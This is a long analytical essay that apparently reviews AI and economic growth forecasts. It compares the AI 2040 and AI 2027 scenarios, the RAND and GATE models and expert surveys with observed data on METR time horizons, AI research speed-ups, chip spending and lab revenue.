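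The input-output calculation can't settle this, because it assumes that robots could do all the work, which Krier disputes. Under that assumption, it shows that the physical economy could double every year or two after a transition of several years. This makes the final step of the scenario's model credible but doesn't support the earlier steps. Not everyone with high expectations of AI expects growth as fast as the scenario's. Moll and Imas, for example, doubt that growth will reach double digits.

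Reviewers who liked the scenario were also cautious about its economics. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the projections "overly optimistic, but not crazy" and thinks the plan would still hold up if the economic effects were much smaller. Andy Masley, an early reviewer quoted there, had no view on whether AI could substitute for human work so easily, but he was surprised at how hard it was to find flaws in the conclusions once he granted the assumptions.

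Slower growth might hurt the plan more than thezvi allows. According to thezvi, AI 2040 rejects a complete shutdown of AI partly because such an agreement would probably be unstable. A growing dividend gives people a reason to support the agreement AI 2040 proposes instead, but at 10 percent growth there would be much less to share.

### Ten years without superintelligence

The scenario has to explain slow AI progress as well as fast economic growth. Millions of AI agents work at expert level for most of a decade, far faster than people can. If they can redesign factories and power grids, they can presumably redesign AI too, and the feedback from automated research should then produce superintelligence long before 2040. This matches AI 2040's own forecast of superintelligence in 2030 if there is no deal. Delaying it until 2040 means spreading a year or two of progress over about eleven years,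 at least a fivefold slowdown.

Thomas Larsen, one of the writers, describes the plan as scaling quickly to AI as capable as top human experts, and only then pausing. After that, the economy can grow by adding more copies of AI without making each one smarter. The deal also limits new algorithms, which worry the writers more than chips do because a discovery can't be undone and secret projects can copy it. Regulators therefore ban the most dangerous kinds of research, and companies have to publish all their AI research. Companies then have less reason to pay for discoveries they can't keep to themselves, which the writers call "a feature, not a bug".

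One reader commenting on AI Futures Project's launch post doubted that the controls on algorithms would achieve much, and thought regulators could use them to slow progress by a factor of two at most. In the reader's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a paper about a training dataset that leaves out some details, and its AI seems subtly smarter afterwards. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also dealing with complaints about bias and about a computing cluster in the ocean that harms fish. By the time anyone acts, companies elsewhere have copied the method.

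A factor of two would not be nearly enough. Algorithms have recently improved threefold a year. At half that pace on a logarithmic scale, they would still improve 1.7-fold a year, or about 420-fold over eleven years, before counting any additional chips. The scenario's date holds only if going from expert-level AI to superintelligence takes a bigger jump than that. AI 2040 forecasts that an unregulated industry would make the same jump within a year or two, so the scenario also requires the feedback from automated research to be extremely strong and the deal to shut it off almost completely.

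Another reader pointed out that publication can attract researchers, since academics like to publish, and so might speed up research instead of slowing it. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, found a similar argument compelling when he heard it on a podcast. He conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation and that transparency alone can't be relied on to produce it.

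The plan's better protection is its control of computing power. Inspectors can count chips, and readers of the launch post suggested relying more heavily on chip controls, or even dismantling the factories that make chips. If new algorithms must be tested in large experiments, as the evidence on past algorithms suggests, then inspectors who watch the big data centres also slow down research. Sudden breakthroughs that need little computing power have been rare, according to a reply in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But an economy that runs on AI labour needs enormous numbers of chips. A data centre that runs millions of agents could also train a better agent, so inspectors have to verify what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

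The scenario's two main numbers are therefore in tension. A 200-fold rise in output requires AI to speed up engineering in nearly every field, including robotics, energy, mining and probably chips. Yet AI research, which needs many of the same skills and runs on the same machines, must barely speed up if superintelligence is not to arrive before 2040.

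## Do models and experts agree about the same scenario?

Most of the checks so far test one scenario with one model, so nobody can tell how much of the result comes from the modeller's own choices. Giving the same scenario to several modellers who work separately helps. If their answers agree, the result probably doesn't depend on one person's judgement. If not, they can look for the assumption that explains the difference. Suppose three economists all accept that AI will do half of office work by 2030, but they forecast growth of 3, 4 and 12 percent. They already agree on what AI will do, so they should compare their other assumptions, such as what jobs displaced workers take next.

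Agreement is weaker evidence when modellers borrow from one another. Ten forecasts that take the same adoption rate from the same study provide little more evidence than one.

### The climate precedent

Climate researchers already pair written scenarios with model projections. Their Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) are five storylines about the twenty-first century, with titles such as "Sustainability", "Regional Rivalry" and "Fossil-fueled development". Each comes with projections of population and education, and three alternative GDP projections from different modelling teams (Buhaug and Vestby, 2019).

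A storyline contains words such as "fragmented", and each team has to turn them into numbers. Leimbach, Kriegler and colleagues (2017), in *Future growth patterns of world regions*, did this mainly by setting how fast productivity grows in the leading economies and how fast poorer countries catch up. Both rates are low in the regional rivalry storyline and high in the fossil-fuelled one. The team took its schooling figures from the common projections but still had to decide how much schooling raises productivity. It counted a workforce with 16 years of education as 4.4 times as productive as one with none. Another team could use the same storyline and schooling figures but choose a different value.

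In Leimbach and colleagues' projections, income per person grows by 1.0 to 2.8 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, depending on the storyline, and ends at 2.4 to 12 times its starting level. When two teams' GDP figures differ for the same storyline and population, the difference can only come from how they model the economy. Three teams produced three sets of figures, so even a detailed storyline does not determine GDP. The latest release also has more than one set, with GDP projections from two teams listed in Riahi and van Vuuren's *New release of the socioeconomic projections of the SSPs (version 3.0)*.

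The SSP storylines don't include an AI boom. Even the fastest of Leimbach and colleagues' five futures has per-person growth of only 2.8 percent, so having more economists put numbers to the SSPs wouldn't make them a test of such a boom.

AI scenario writers have borrowed the SSPs' storylines more readily than their use of competing modelling teams. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, drew on the SSPs when it designed its AI scenarios. Its team started from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI automates AI research, which give 512 possible futures. The team then used judgement and discussion to discard the inconsistent or implausible ones. It ruled out, for example, an escalating race between the United States and China without automated AI research. A second team might have kept that future, since governments could race over military uses of AI alone.

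### Three scenarios in Boston

The Threshold 2030 conference came closer to the climate approach. In October 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis and the forecasting platform Metaculus brought 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters to Boston and gave them three scenarios for 2030. In the mildest, AI systems are better versions of 2024 language models and act only on instructions. In the middle one, they outperform people at 95 percent of well-defined tasks but need supervision. In the strongest, they outperform people at all cognitive work and can replace almost any employee.

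Participants first wrote about each scenario on their own. They then formed five groups, which covered productivity, the spread of AI, inequality, developing countries and quality of life. The groups drew diagrams of cause and effect and used them to predict measurable quantities under the strongest scenario. The group on the spread of AI, for instance, traced the share of cognitive work that AI does to access, regulation, implementation and cost. The conference produced a useful list of mechanisms for modellers to include and more than eighty forecasting questions. But because each group chose a different subject, no two answered the same question, so the conference couldn't show how much a result depends on who does the modelling.

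Some Metaculus participants who wrote about the strongest scenario imagined 40 percent unemployment. Yet when Metaculus asked for forecasts, participants expected only slightly higher world unemployment in 2030, 9 percent fewer programmers and a stable labour share of income. These answers don't conflict, because the forecasts didn't assume that the strongest scenario would happen. Participants may have thought it unlikely, or thought that even very capable AI would spread slowly. To find out which, the organisers would have had to ask for forecasts that assumed the scenario.

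### A survey that fixes the scenario

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the experts they contacted finished it. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region made little difference.

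Respondents in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* predicted how the US economy would develop, first without a set scenario and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems "surpass humans in most cognitive and physical tasks". They compress years of research into months or days, outperform every freelance software engineer, paralegal and clerical worker, and write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and negotiate the contracts. Robots can help in any home or factory. The paper's summary also includes AI that performs like a highly competent chief executive. The economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average.

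The experts expect annual GDP growth to rise to around 4 percent if the scenario comes true. The table gives each group's median forecast.

| | Own expectation, 2025–29 | Rapid, 2025–29 | Own expectation, 2045–49 | Rapid, 2045–49 | 10th to 90th percentile, rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
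| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Nobody was asked about growth from 2030 to 2044. The scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, after the earlier period is over and 14 years before the later one starts. The figures in the table therefore don't rule out a decade-long boom in between, followed by a return to 4 percent growth, but the economists' other answers make one unlikely. Under rapid progress, they expect the median household's income, after inflation, to rise from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050, or 0.8 percent a year. A boom would have to add almost nothing to the typical household's income to fit that forecast.

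### Tools and agents

RAND modelled a similar premise with equations. In its "Tool World", AI only makes people more productive. In its "Agent World", AI systems work on their own at least as well as people and can multiply. The production function in Agent World is:

output = K^0.35 × [A × (people + ω × agents)]^0.65

K is ordinary capital, A is technology and ω is the number of people whose work one agent does. The number of agents equals the stock of AI computing hardware multiplied by a conversion rate, χ. In Tool World, the number of agents in this formula is zero. Similarly, in research, an AI tool makes a human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive, whereas an AI agent counts as 1 to 20 additional researchers.

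RAND simulated both worlds 1,000 times from 2025 to 2045, using a different random combination of values each time. Tool World grows 2.0 percent a year on average, barely more than the 1.8 percent without AI. Agent World grows 5.8 percent on average but only 4.6 percent in the median run. The gap between the two worlds averages 3.8 percentage points, with a median of 2.6.

The average gap is higher than the median because the gap rarely falls below zero but can be very large. At worst, agents add almost nothing, and Tool World comes out ahead in only about 2 percent of runs, by about 0.1 points. The large gaps arise because the model multiplies several very uncertain numbers. The value of ω ranges from 1 to 10, χ varies by a factor of a thousand, and investment in computing hardware ranges from 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP. When all of these are high, agents also take over research and growth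 accelerates sharply. In runs where agents make up more than 90 percent of researchers, Agent World is growing over 30 points faster by 2045. A few large gaps raise the average much more than the median. For example, gaps of 1, 2, 2.6, 4 and 9.4 points have a median of 2.6 and an average of 3.8.

Compounding exaggerates the difference. RAND reports that Agent World's economy is on average 3.6 times as large as Tool World's in 2045, but with the median gap it would be only about 1.7 times as large, which better describes a typical run.

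The direction of the gap was almost certain from the start because RAND defines Tool World as an economy limited by its human population. Agent World also assumes that AI agents are safe, substitute perfectly for people and cause no disruption when they arrive. Given these favorable assumptions, the size of the gap is mainly useful as an upper estimate for AI of a given efficiency.

### Matching the forecasts

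We can call the survey and the models contradictory only if their years, countries and definitions match. Epoch AI's GATE, which gives much faster growth, is a poor match because it covers the whole world and lets a planner direct all investment. The figures from RAND and from Korinek and colleagues are closer matches because both are based on the United States. The table shows all the results as average annual growth over the same years. To convert them, we assume that the survey forecasts change evenly between the two periods, and that the economy in Korinek and colleagues' model would grow 2 percent a year without AI.

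| | Years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, rapid progress | 2025–29 | 3.3% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario | 2025–29 | about 3.6% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 2025–29 | about 7.9% |
| Economists, rapid progress | 2025–45 | about 3.4% |
| AI experts, rapid progress | 2025–45 | about 4.3% |
| RAND, Agent World, median run | 2025–45 | 4.6% |
| RAND, Agent World, average | 2025–45 | 5.8% |

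Much of the apparent conflict between models and experts disappears when comparable figures are used. The extreme scenario's best-known figure, 15.4 percent, is for its final year, so it can't be compared with a five-year average. For 2025–29, the surveyed economists' forecast is close to the substantial scenario, in which people use AI in 12 percent of work. Over the longer period, RAND's median run nearly matches the AI experts' forecast and is 1.2 points above the economists'. Using RAND's average instead would double the gap with the economists.

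The match with the AI experts may be partly luck. RAND calls its ranges for χ and ω highly speculative, and different ranges would move the median. The disagreement with the economists is also more serious than the 1.2-point gap makes it look, because many of RAND's runs have few agents due to scarce or inefficient computing, while the rapid scenario assumes AI that is as cheap and reliable as people. A model with that assumption would probably show faster growth than RAND's median run.

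### Why the economists expect so little

In their written reasons, economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Their forecasts of AI use fit this view. Under rapid progress, they expect generative AI to assist with 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. But slow adoption should delay growth to later years, and their growth forecast barely rises, from 3.3 to 3.5 percent. The AI experts' forecast rises from 3.7 to 5.3 percent, as we would expect if adoption were merely slow. Slow adoption therefore explains the economists' forecast for the 2020s much better than their forecast for the 2040s.

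Unautomated tasks could hold down growth for longer. The scenario refers only to "most" tasks, and economists expect care and service jobs to grow from 46 percent of the labour force to 57 percent by 2050. But bottlenecks alone don't bring growth down to 3.5 percent. If AI did 60 percent of tasks at no cost by the late 2040s, output would rise 3.7-fold under the formula for unautomated tasks, even at an elasticity of 0.3. Over 20 years, that is almost 7 percent a year on top of ordinary growth.

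AI's work may not be free, however. Karger and colleagues told respondents that a capability counts only if AI has it "as inexpensively and as reliably as humans". AI can meet that condition without costing less than human workers, so an economist can accept the whole scenario and still forecast modest growth in 2030. This reasoning is much harder to defend for the late 2040s, after two more decades of falling computing costs, at least for office work.

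Economists also expect labor force participation to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. Even if output fell in proportion, annual growth would be only about half a percentage point lower.

Some respondents may have pictured a milder version of the scenario because they considered it unlikely. Karger and colleagues found that respondents who departed from the scenario's wording usually assumed slower progress in robotics. Other answers also suggest this. The scenario has AI outperforming all paralegals and clerical workers, yet economists expect white-collar jobs to keep about a fifth of the labour force until 2050. Assuming rapid progress also made no statistically detectable difference to their predictions of which occupations would grow by 2030, though the sample was small. An economist could defend these answers by arguing that customers will insist on human professionals,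 but that preference would have to be very strong.

Respondents may also have anchored on historical growth and adjusted too little. The survey page displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues accept that this could have influenced the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that several economists doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has sustained it. That is a reasonable argument about ordinary technology, but the scenario describes something without precedent. Hiding the historical charts from a random half of respondents would be a simple way to measure their effect.

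Slow adoption is enough to explain the forecast for 2025–29. The forecast for 2045–49 probably also depends on anchoring or a softened premise, because the economists' own figures for AI use would otherwise suggest faster growth.

### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and much less about economics. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, which are useful for testing this claim. Twelve are between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points, and the other two are 18 and 30.

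The figures measure different things. Acemoglu's 0.07 is for US productivity, and the IMF's 0.2 is for European productivity. Epoch AI's 30 is the growth rate of the whole world economy. The 18, from a 2024 paper by Korinek and Suh, is also a total growth rate, so AI's contribution is about two points less. After correcting for these differences, the two high forecasts are still far above the rest.

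Cunningham's account explains that gap well. Both high forecasts come from models in which AI eventually automates all work, while the lower ones mostly assume tools like those of 2023 to 2025. Goldman Sachs, for example, left out robots and outdoor work. Korinek's papers are a useful comparison because they come from the same economist. Full automation within 20 years gives growth of 18 percent, while the modest scenario of 2026 raises GDP by only 1.6 percent by 2030. The models also differ, but the assumption about AI accounts for most of the difference between the results.

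Differences in the assumed AI explain less of the variation among the 12 lower forecasts. The highest is 40 times the lowest, although they assume broadly similar AI. At the top of this range, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek assume that AI makes cognitive workers, who produce 60 percent of output, 30 percent more productive, and they add a permanent boost from faster innovation. Acemoglu assumes that firms profitably automate only 4.6 percent of tasks in ten years and includes no such boost. These disagreements are mostly about costs, adoption and innovation. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) also traces the range of forecasts to three assumptions.

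The 12 forecasts are also less independent than they look. The European Central Bank and the IMF both use Acemoglu's method. The IMF and the Penn Wharton Budget Model both use his estimate that 23 percent of exposed tasks are worth automating. The Bank for International Settlements took its productivity boost of 1.5 points from earlier estimates, including Goldman Sachs's. So the cluster of low numbers comes from only a few separate judgements.

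The survey counts more directly against Cunningham's claim. Karger and colleagues attribute about 84 percent of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 to each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1 percent to disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress, and only 0.3 percent to disagreement about how likely rapid progress is. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were nearly the same. Moll and Imas's view also counts against the claim, since they expect a great deal from AI and still regard growth of 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline.

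The 0.3 percent is somewhat too low. Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so disagreement about which of the two is likelier counts as disagreement about economics. The correction would be small, because the economists' growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. A bigger problem is that the rapid scenario has no upper limit. One respondent may imagine AI that barely meets the description and another may imagine superintelligence, and the calculation counts the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economics.

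The more growth people expect from rapid AI progress, the more their forecasts depend on how likely they think that progress is. For 2025–29, the economists forecast growth of 2.0 percent with slow AI progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. Weighted by the probabilities they gave, these average 2.5 percent, which matches their overall forecast. Doubling the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 28 percent would raise that average by only about 0.14 percentage points. The same change would add about 1.8 points to the forecast of someone who thinks rapid progress would bring 15 percent growth.

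## How have the models compared with events so far?

Forecasters can agree and still all be wrong, so their models need to be checked against events. A prediction made in advance is a harder test of a model than a fit to past data, because the modeller can't adjust the model after seeing the result. For example, titotal's two curves fitted METR's early measurements about equally well, so only later measurements can count against either.

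A correct prediction is stronger evidence for a model when rival models gave the outcome a lower probability. Suppose one model gives an outcome an 80 percent chance, another gives it 10 percent, and the outcome occurs. The odds in favour of the first model over the second then rise eightfold. If the second model had given it 70 percent, the odds would rise by only a seventh. Almost everyone expected AI companies to buy more chips, so a forecaster who predicted only that deserves little credit.

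Modellers also have to be clear about which prediction they are testing. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the time horizon at 80 percent success had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the illustrative curve they had published, which contained an error.

### Time horizons

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, while the best model of March 2025 reached about an hour. At the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported, the horizon would have reached only about 7 hours by November 2026. This is strong evidence against the forecast that the seven-month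 trend would continue.

It is harder to say whether growth is faster than exponential or just a steeper exponential. The table shows how many times longer the horizon becomes after March 2025 on four paths, before any help from AI. The last column is the accelerating curve from *AI 2027*'s timelines model.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.5 months | Every 3.6 months | First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter |
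|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 2.7 times | 4.7 times | 6.9 times | 5.2 times |
| November 2026 | 7 times | 22 times | 47 times | 48 times |
| September 2027 | 20 times | 102 times | 320 times | 1,380 times |

In November 2026 the last two paths are almost at the same point, so the level of the horizon can't separate them. Their slopes differ, because by then a doubling on the accelerating curve takes only 2.5 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, which is also a doubling every 3.6 months. If the trend were accelerating as *AI 2027* assumed, this later estimate of the doubling time should have been shorter. This favours the steeper exponential, but only weakly, because a fitted trend averages over its whole period, and the accelerating curve's average doubling time over these 20 months is also 3.6 months. The post also forecast a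 slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing power, but there is no sign of one yet.

The measured rise from one hour to 27 hours works out at a doubling every 4.2 months, slower than the reported trend, but METR also changed the set of tasks between the two measurements. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises. The 80 percent horizon was 15 minutes in early 2025, within that range, so some of its later growth may have been easier to achieve. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, which gives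 no reason to expect the horizon's growth to slow down or speed up.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a reanalysis that allows for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and its doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, a range equal to more than eight months of progress. The growth rate could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

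Checkable tasks are also the easiest for companies to train AI on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's update included some of this harder-to-check work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

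*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the forecasts with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam extrapolates a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success for September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. The extrapolation exaggerates the gap, since METR's own figure of 27 hours is for 50 percent success. If the two thresholds are still as far apart as in early 2025, METR's result corresponds to just under 7 hours at 80 percent, or about 34 times OpenAI's figure. Impossible requests also distort the comparison, because no AI can reach 80 percent at any length if more than one request in five can't be done at all.

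A thirtyfold gap would still be a serious problem for models that convert time horizons into a share of automated research. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply, but this is weaker evidence because researchers give better agents harder work. Laboratories could settle much of this by testing each new model on the same sample of real tasks.

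### The speed of AI research

In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026, which makes overall progress 1.25 times as fast as it would be without AI. Most estimates from the time are about coding, which is only one part of research. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study in which AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. This is probably an underestimate, because people who rely on AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff put the factor at 4 in the company's April survey, and Kokotajlo settled on 2.

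*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a speed-up factor of 1.2 for overall progress in May 2026, which is close to the story's 1.25 but a few months late. This assessment isn't firm, because the team judged the same prediction much more harshly in February. As the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out, the team's estimates then put the speed-up at only 17 percent of what the story predicted.

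The most important new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimate relies on an index that combines many tests. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the index rose about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 points a year since then, which is 1.9 times as fast. Other assumptions about how hard the tests are give factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

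Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including evidence that growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could show a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that only unreleased models make a lasting acceleration clear. The result surprised people who follow the subject closely, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

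Lifland and colleagues convert METR's figures into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9) and conclude that research is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. A simpler conversion shows no such lead. If algorithms account for half of progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 means that algorithmic progress is 2.4 times as fast as it would be without AI. *AI 2027* reaches that speed between early 2026, when its multiplier is 1.5, and January 2027, when it is 3. METR's range is also wide. If AI's share is 80 percent throughout, the low end matches the scenario in early 2026 and the high end matches it in March 2027, so it is safer to describe research as roughly on schedule.

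Other companies' accounts are more mixed. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but that the overall pace would probably rise less than counts of code and experiments. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

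Yet in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both statements could be true if AI is doing a growing share of the research while ideas get harder to find, so that progress continues at the same rate. The effect may also have become visible only after October. But an index measured over time is better evidence about speed than a remark in an interview, and Google's index shows a different result from Anthropic's. Until Google publishes newer figures, the finding that progress has sped up to about twice the old pace applies to only one company.

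### Chips and revenue

The forecasts of computing power have held up well. *AI 2027*'s figures for worldwide spending on AI data centres are close to the estimates Windfall Trust reports for capital spending by the five largest cloud companies.

| Year | *AI 2027*, AI data centres worldwide | Five largest cloud companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $400 billion | $380 billion |
| 2026 | $600 billion | $755 billion (estimate) |
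| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1.09 trillion (estimate) |

The definitions differ, since the cloud companies also buy equipment for other purposes and many other firms buy AI chips. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged compute growth to be mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run. In February, their best but very unsure guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. If they are right, abilities kept rising without substantially larger training runs. Forecasting models in which ability depends on effective compute can fit this only if algorithmic progress was faster or training is defined more broadly.

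Revenue was harder to predict, and forecasters in a separate survey underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. *AI 2027* came closer. It had its leading company making $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The scenario was less accurate on OpenAI's valuation, which reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the story.

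If revenue grows at a constant rate from that $18 billion to the story's $100 billion in mid-2027, it reaches about $51 billion by the end of November 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts OpenAI's actual revenue at about $50 billion. But that figure had barely changed in two months, and reaching $100 billion by mid-2027 requires growth of 10 percent a month. According to a reply from the AI Futures Project side on Second Thoughts, revenue at the leading laboratories is now above the story's figure.

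### Revisions to the AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts both because of new data and because it changed its equations. In December 2025 it moved its forecast for automated coding three to five years later, and wrote that modelling changes had altered its views more than new data had. Time horizons were growing on schedule at that point, so slow progress did not prompt the change. In Davidson's model, the equations stayed the same and the forecast changed only because of new data on compute and algorithms.

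In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR had just reported faster growth in time horizons, which also supports an earlier date. That report reflected changes to METR's tests as well as new data about AI, because METR had added longer tasks and removed flawed ones.

The August 2026 update moved the dates only slightly but changed the model a good deal. The team added two ways of estimating when coding will be automated, one from AI company revenue and one from how much AI speeds up programmers. A simple version of the second assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's medians were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Starting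 instead from a speed-up of 1.2, the top of METR's range for programmers, gives May 2029, and starting from 4, the figure in Anthropic's survey, gives September 2027.

Both new methods gave dates close to the one from time horizons. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence, since he had chosen the inputs without calculating the results. The reason is modest because he chose all the inputs and the three methods share the model's assumptions about compute and staff. The team also began to simulate the training needed to apply new algorithms, which lengthened takeoff somewhat.

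Kokotajlo also compared events with the pace of *AI 2027*. At about 75 percent of that pace, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent, in early 2028. The percentage depends on the averaging method. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58 to 66 percent by averaging over categories of prediction, but 75 percent from the mean of individual predictions and 84 percent from the median. One of the slowest items was the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, scores rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but actual scores reached 74.5 percent.

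Less than three months after the August update, the new model failed a test. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team, it had assigned a probability below 4 percent to AI speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November 2026. After the team accepted METR's estimate, everyone who wrote the update came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI development. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that such a system would arrive before 2029.

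This time new data drove the change, but the change depends mostly on one assessment of one company. If AI caused 40 percent of Anthropic's acceleration instead of 80 percent, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.4, and the model's error would be smaller. The team also reran its model and kept only the simulations that matched a speed-up of 1.7. Half of those have a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. These simulations came from the unlikely edge of the August forecast, so the result depends on the unusual settings that produced them. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error and reached no firm conclusion, so there is little reason to trust its date over those from the simpler extrapolations.

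### GATE's economy and the real one

GATE's default path departed from events in its first year. It puts AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, about 66 times what the five largest cloud companies spent on all their capital projects that year. World output grew a little over 3 percent in 2025, and GATE's default path has growth reaching 23 percent in 2027, about seven times that rate.

Real investors lack the planner's knowledge and control, so running GATE with real spending is a fairer test of how it models the technology. With $400 billion of spending in 2025, GATE's chip stock grows 2.3-fold and its software improves 1.7-fold, so effective compute grows about fourfold. Recent estimates of 3.3-fold growth in the world's AI chips and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency imply about tenfold growth. GATE predicts far too much investment and too little technical progress per dollar.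 These errors partly cancel out, so its default date for full automation, which the AI Futures Project gives as 2034, could be about right despite them.

### Which models the record favours

The evidence on research speed counts most against models in which a shortage of chips stops extra research labour from helping. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's progress sped up as its research labour accelerated, even though its compute growth did not. The AI Futures Project estimates from METR's figures that algorithmic progress has become 2.4 times as fast. That is above the limit in a model with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labour and compute, where extra labour can at most double research effort. The AI Futures Model's elasticity of 0.87 is compatible with the data. Both values would be compatible if AI caused only 40 percent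 of the acceleration.

Davidson does not think this settles whether automated research would keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips. Chip shortages could start to slow progress later, and some algorithms may work only in ever larger training runs. Some of the recent gains also came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a given effort. People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration have to give more weight to explanations of that kind, but easier progress also strengthens the feedback loop. Davidson raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion only moderately and thinks it still "could go either way".

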